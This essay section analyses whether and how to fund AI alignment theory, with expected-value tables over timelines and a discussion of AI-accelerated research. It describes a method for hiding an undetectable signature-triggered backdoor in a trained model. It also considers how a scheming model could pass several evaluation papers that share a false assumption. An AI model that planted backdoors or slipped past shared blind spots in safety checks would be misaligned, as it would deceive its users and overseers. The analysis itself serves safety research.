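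Funders also find it hard to tell good theory from bad. In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, a researcher who values theory describes some projects that were a thin excuse for scientists to pursue their hobbies, and others that were "scientific word salad" but won grants because no funder had the background to notice. Good theorists fall into "elegance traps", where they keep extending a programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas. The researcher also complains that people who know about these failures often dismiss even mild new ideas as too theoretical.

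The main reply is that engineers could learn from steam engine failures because each boiler explosion did limited damage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment lacks such safe feedback. If researchers wrongly conclude that a very capable system is safe, they may find out only after a catastrophe. Cryptographers faced a similar problem, because testing can't show that no attack exists, and in cryptography theory did lead practice.

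But this only shows that relying on experiments is dangerous. It doesn't make the theorems easier to prove, and theorists without feedback can also go wrong for years. The sceptics are probably right about most attempts at a general theory of deep learning. Their objection applies less to debate, or to the Alignment Research Center's estimates of what a network will do, because researchers can test both on today's models.

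### Learning what can't work

A theorist may help without building anything, by proving that a plan can't succeed. In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues described a way for a dishonest company to hide a backdoor in a model it trains for a customer. The company adds a step that checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid digital signature. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the secret signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input that sets off the backdoor, so testing the model on any practical number of inputs won't reveal it. Customers can use this theorem without a new product, by no longer relying on tests alone when the supplier may be dishonest.

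Proofs that a goal is impossible can also lead to better goals. Dwork proved that no useful database could meet Dalenius's standard of privacy, and differential privacy followed. Resolution's founders say that if they found only obstacles, they would publicise them, and they give this as one reason for staying independent of AI companies.

Impossibility theorems can mislead as well. Blum and Rivest's theorem about three-neuron networks had no bearing on whether engineers could train far larger ones, and the apparent limit on computing edit distance rested on a false hypothesis. The backdoor theorem assumes that someone planted the backdoor deliberately, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces anything similar. An impossibility result is most useful when its assumptions match a system that people are about to rely on. It can do harm if it leads people to abandon a method that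 would have worked.

### A worked calculation

We can set out a funder's decision as follows:

expected benefit = chance of a usable result × chance it arrives in time × value

The sixteen dated results give an estimate for the middle term, the chance that a useful result arrives in time. All of them were eventually useful, so this chance is roughly the share that reached practice within a given number of years. The other inputs below are assumptions.

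- **Cost:** $160 million, the size of Resolution's grant.
- **Chance of a usable result:** 10 percent (assumed).
- **Value:** $16 billion. This assumes that a disaster would cost $16 trillion and that the result would lower its probability by a tenth of a percentage point.

If one of the sixteen results arrived within the window, the expected benefit is 10 percent × 1/16 × $16 billion, or $100 million. Each further result adds $100 million, so the benefit justifies the cost only if at least two arrived in time.

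| Years available | First system in time | Expected benefit | Wide use in time | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 16 | $100 million | 0 of 16 | $0 |
| 5 | 3 of 16 | $300 million | 0 of 16 | $0 |
| 10 | 3 of 16 | $300 million | 1 of 16 | $100 million |
| 20 | 11 of 16 | $1.1 billion | 5 of 16 | $500 million |

Which columns apply depends on how a disaster would happen. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced company, a first system there may be enough, and by that standard the grant is worth its cost with five years available. If any of several companies could cause the disaster, the method has to be in wide use, and the grant needs somewhere between ten and twenty years to be worth its cost.

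The true chance may be above zero even where the table shows a zero. If results had a 17 percent chance of reaching wide use within five years, about one in twenty samples of sixteen would contain none that did.

Nobody knows how many years remain before powerful AI, so a funder should average over the possibilities. Suppose the chances are 30 percent for three years, 20 percent for five, and 25 percent each for ten and twenty. The expected benefit is then $440 million if a first system is enough and $150 million if wide use is necessary. In the first case, the twenty-year possibility contributes $275 million of the $440 million. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years can therefore still have good reason to fund theory, unless they are nearly certain of that timeline.

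These figures overstate the benefit in one respect, because they count the lags from publication rather than from when the research is funded. If finding the result takes three years, the expected benefit falls to $345 million for a first system and $75 million for wide use. Some alignment results, such as the debate theorems, already exist, so the delay may be shorter for work that builds on them.

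The assumed inputs matter even more. If the chance of a usable result is 2 percent instead of 10, the $440 million becomes $88 million, and the grant is not worth its cost. If the result would lower the probability of disaster by a full percentage point, every figure is ten times larger, and the grant looks excellent even at 2 percent. The prize papers are a poor guide to the chance of a usable result. People directly use about a fifth of them, but the prize papers were among the best in an established field, while a large programme would produce many papers in a young one.

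Even a theory grant whose benefits exceed its cost may not be the best use of the money. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they aren't trustworthy. Companies can apply some of that work to current models. With only three years available, a theory grant has to compete with projects whose results can be used almost immediately.

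### If AI speeds up the research

Past lags may be a poor guide now that AI can do theoretical research. In 2026 AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, found the exponent of matrix multiplication and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They are also good at long calculations. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a particle physics calculation that had seemed out of reach. Claude did it within about a month. If a lack of proofs was what delayed alignment theory, much of the delay could soon disappear.

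Estimates of the overall speed-up vary widely. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this and other evidence to estimate that current AI could roughly double research output in computational fields, and that further automation could multiply it by up to 16. Both figures are scenarios, not forecasts, and the higher one assumes AI takes over every non-physical stage of research, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). More output doesn't necessarily mean shorter lags, but a factor of two is a reasonable starting assumption.

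The next table repeats the count with the research lag halved and then with both the research and adoption lags halved. Shortening the adoption lag can't change the date of a first system, so the second case has a column only for wide use.

| Years available | First system, research lag halved | Wide use, research lag halved | Wide use, both lags halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
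| 5 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| 10 | 11 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| 20 | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

If the assumed chances for each window stay the same, the expected benefit of a first system rises from $440 million to $825 million. The expected benefit of wide use rises from $150 million to $275 million if only the research lag is halved, and to $445 million if both lags are halved. Wide use becomes worth paying for, but nearly all of the gain comes from the ten- and twenty-year windows.

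Faster research alone would do little to help meet the shortest deadlines. Even if AI eliminated every research lag, only two of the sixteen results would be in wide use within five years, because the others took at least six years to spread. If AI somehow made both the research and adoption lags fifteen times shorter, at least twelve would be in wide use within three years. So for anyone who expects powerful AI soon and thinks every developer must use the alignment method, the most important question is whether AI speeds up adoption.

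Surveys of scientists suggest that AI has so far helped more with the early stages of research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that scientists who use AI save nearly seven hours a week on average, but that the bottlenecks have moved to later stages. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 percent of the 637 scientists in the same survey said their main bottleneck had shifted towards stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users.

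OpenAI's survey is more optimistic. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of respondents expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that they were judging a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are therefore forecasts and don't show that AI has already sped up discovery.

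Theory does have an advantage here, since a computer can check a proof but a biologist has to test a predicted protein in a laboratory. But checking proofs rarely held up the sixteen results. General zero-knowledge proofs, for example, lacked an efficient construction. AI may well find efficient constructions faster, because a program's speed is easy to measure. However, many of the algorithms that AI found in 2026 are galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice, so faster discovery doesn't guarantee useful algorithms.

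### Research that is hard to check

Alignment research may gain less from AI than other theory. Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into "crisp" ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right, and "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. The most worrying are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately dishonest model reveals about a much more capable one.

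Their argument doesn't depend on AI systems sabotaging the research. If people train a system by rewarding work that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. An AI system may also make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers don't know to look for. In most sciences later experiments would expose such errors, but an error in alignment research could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone catches the mistake.

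Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. To illustrate with our own assumed numbers, suppose the model is as likely as not to be scheming. An honest model always passes each paper's test, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would let any model pass every test. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9 percent. Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share such an assumption.

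Irving and Jacob Pfau, who wrote the paper with two others, went on to help found Resolution, which depends on automated research more than almost any other alignment organisation. They still hold the paper's view, and they are not confident that automation will work in time. They estimate that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and are betting that theory offers a second way to catch errors, because an idea has to survive both experiments and attempts to prove something about it.

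Joe Carlsmith reached a partly similar view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods, and less hopeful about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He suggests first using AI to do a vast amount of the research that is easier to evaluate, including research on how to evaluate the rest.

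Alignment theory contains both kinds. A proof of a theorem about debate is about as easy to check as any research can be. It is much harder to check whether the theorem's definition of a stable argument fits real arguments, and an early version of that definition was wrong. Schwartz (2026) describes a similar experience in *Claude-shaped science*. When Claude applied his methods of exact calculation to ecology, population genetics and other subjects, the results were often correct but unremarkable until experts in those subjects steered it towards questions they cared about. Assuming that AI will halve the research lag may therefore be too optimistic for alignment theory as a whole, even if AI shortens the time to prove a given theorem by much more than half.

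### Choices that depend on the inputs

Funders who think each line of research has only a small chance of success should support many. Suppose ten lines each have a 2 percent chance of delivering in time. The chance that at least one does is 18 percent if the lines are independent, but only 2 percent if they all succeed or fail together. Ten teams that all take human judgement as their standard are therefore less diversified than they seem. Resolution gives its research directors a good deal of autonomy, but they share a chief scientist and, for now, a single funder, so groups such as RESI and the Alignment Research Center add more variety than their size suggests.

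The National Science Foundation spread its money much more widely, supporting nearly 400 theory projects by 1980, most of them presumably built around one researcher. Resolution's grant could pay for 400 projects at $400,000 each. But a large organisation can exchange ideas between teams more quickly, and can provide the security that an AI company may demand before sharing its best model. These advantages probably matter more if only a few years are available. The case for many small grants is stronger over twenty years, because there is time to see which ones produce useful results. Resolution's founders also mention a shortage of experienced researchers, and a larger grant doesn't help much if several new institutes are trying to hire the same people.

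Because proofs are getting easier to produce, funders should also change what they pay people to do. When a proof took a year, it made sense to judge theorists by their theorems. If AI can produce one in a day, the scarce skill is knowing what to prove, and Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A funder could pay one group to define, say, honest behaviour, and another to look for systems that satisfy the definition but plainly aren't honest, before anyone spends much on proofs. RESI plans to use AI to stress-test definitions in roughly this way. Funders shouldn't always insist on having the definition first, because in cryptography the first constructions came before the definition.

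Contact with developers matters most when research is fast. If research lags were halved, eleven of the sixteen results would have a first system within ten years, but only four would be in wide use. If all eleven then spread within a year, as lattice encryption and separation logic did, all would be in wide use, and the expected benefit would rise from $400 million to $1.1 billion. The designers of TLS 1.3 showed one way to speed up adoption when they asked theorists to examine drafts that could still be changed. A grant could pay for theorists to work with a company's training team, or require a trial on a real model before releasing money for a second stage. Theorists who work this closely with companies lose some independence. Resolution's founders stayed outside the AI companies partly because they might have to raise the alarm, and partly because they think safety research inside them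 has narrowed to too few approaches.

Slower AI development would give theorists more time, but how much that helps depends on the speed of research. At past speeds, three of the sixteen results have a first system within five years, and the extra time adds no more by year ten. With research lags halved, three have one within five years and eleven within ten. Slower development and faster research therefore help more together than separately. The exact size of the jump is partly an accident of the small sample, since none of the sixteen research lags fell between five and thirteen years. A slowdown could also delay the AI tools that make research faster, unless it applied only to training more capable models and left theorists free to use existing ones. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automated research than Bowkis and colleagues are, but he still considers restraint in developing AI extremely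 important, because even very good automated researchers might not have enough time to finish the work.
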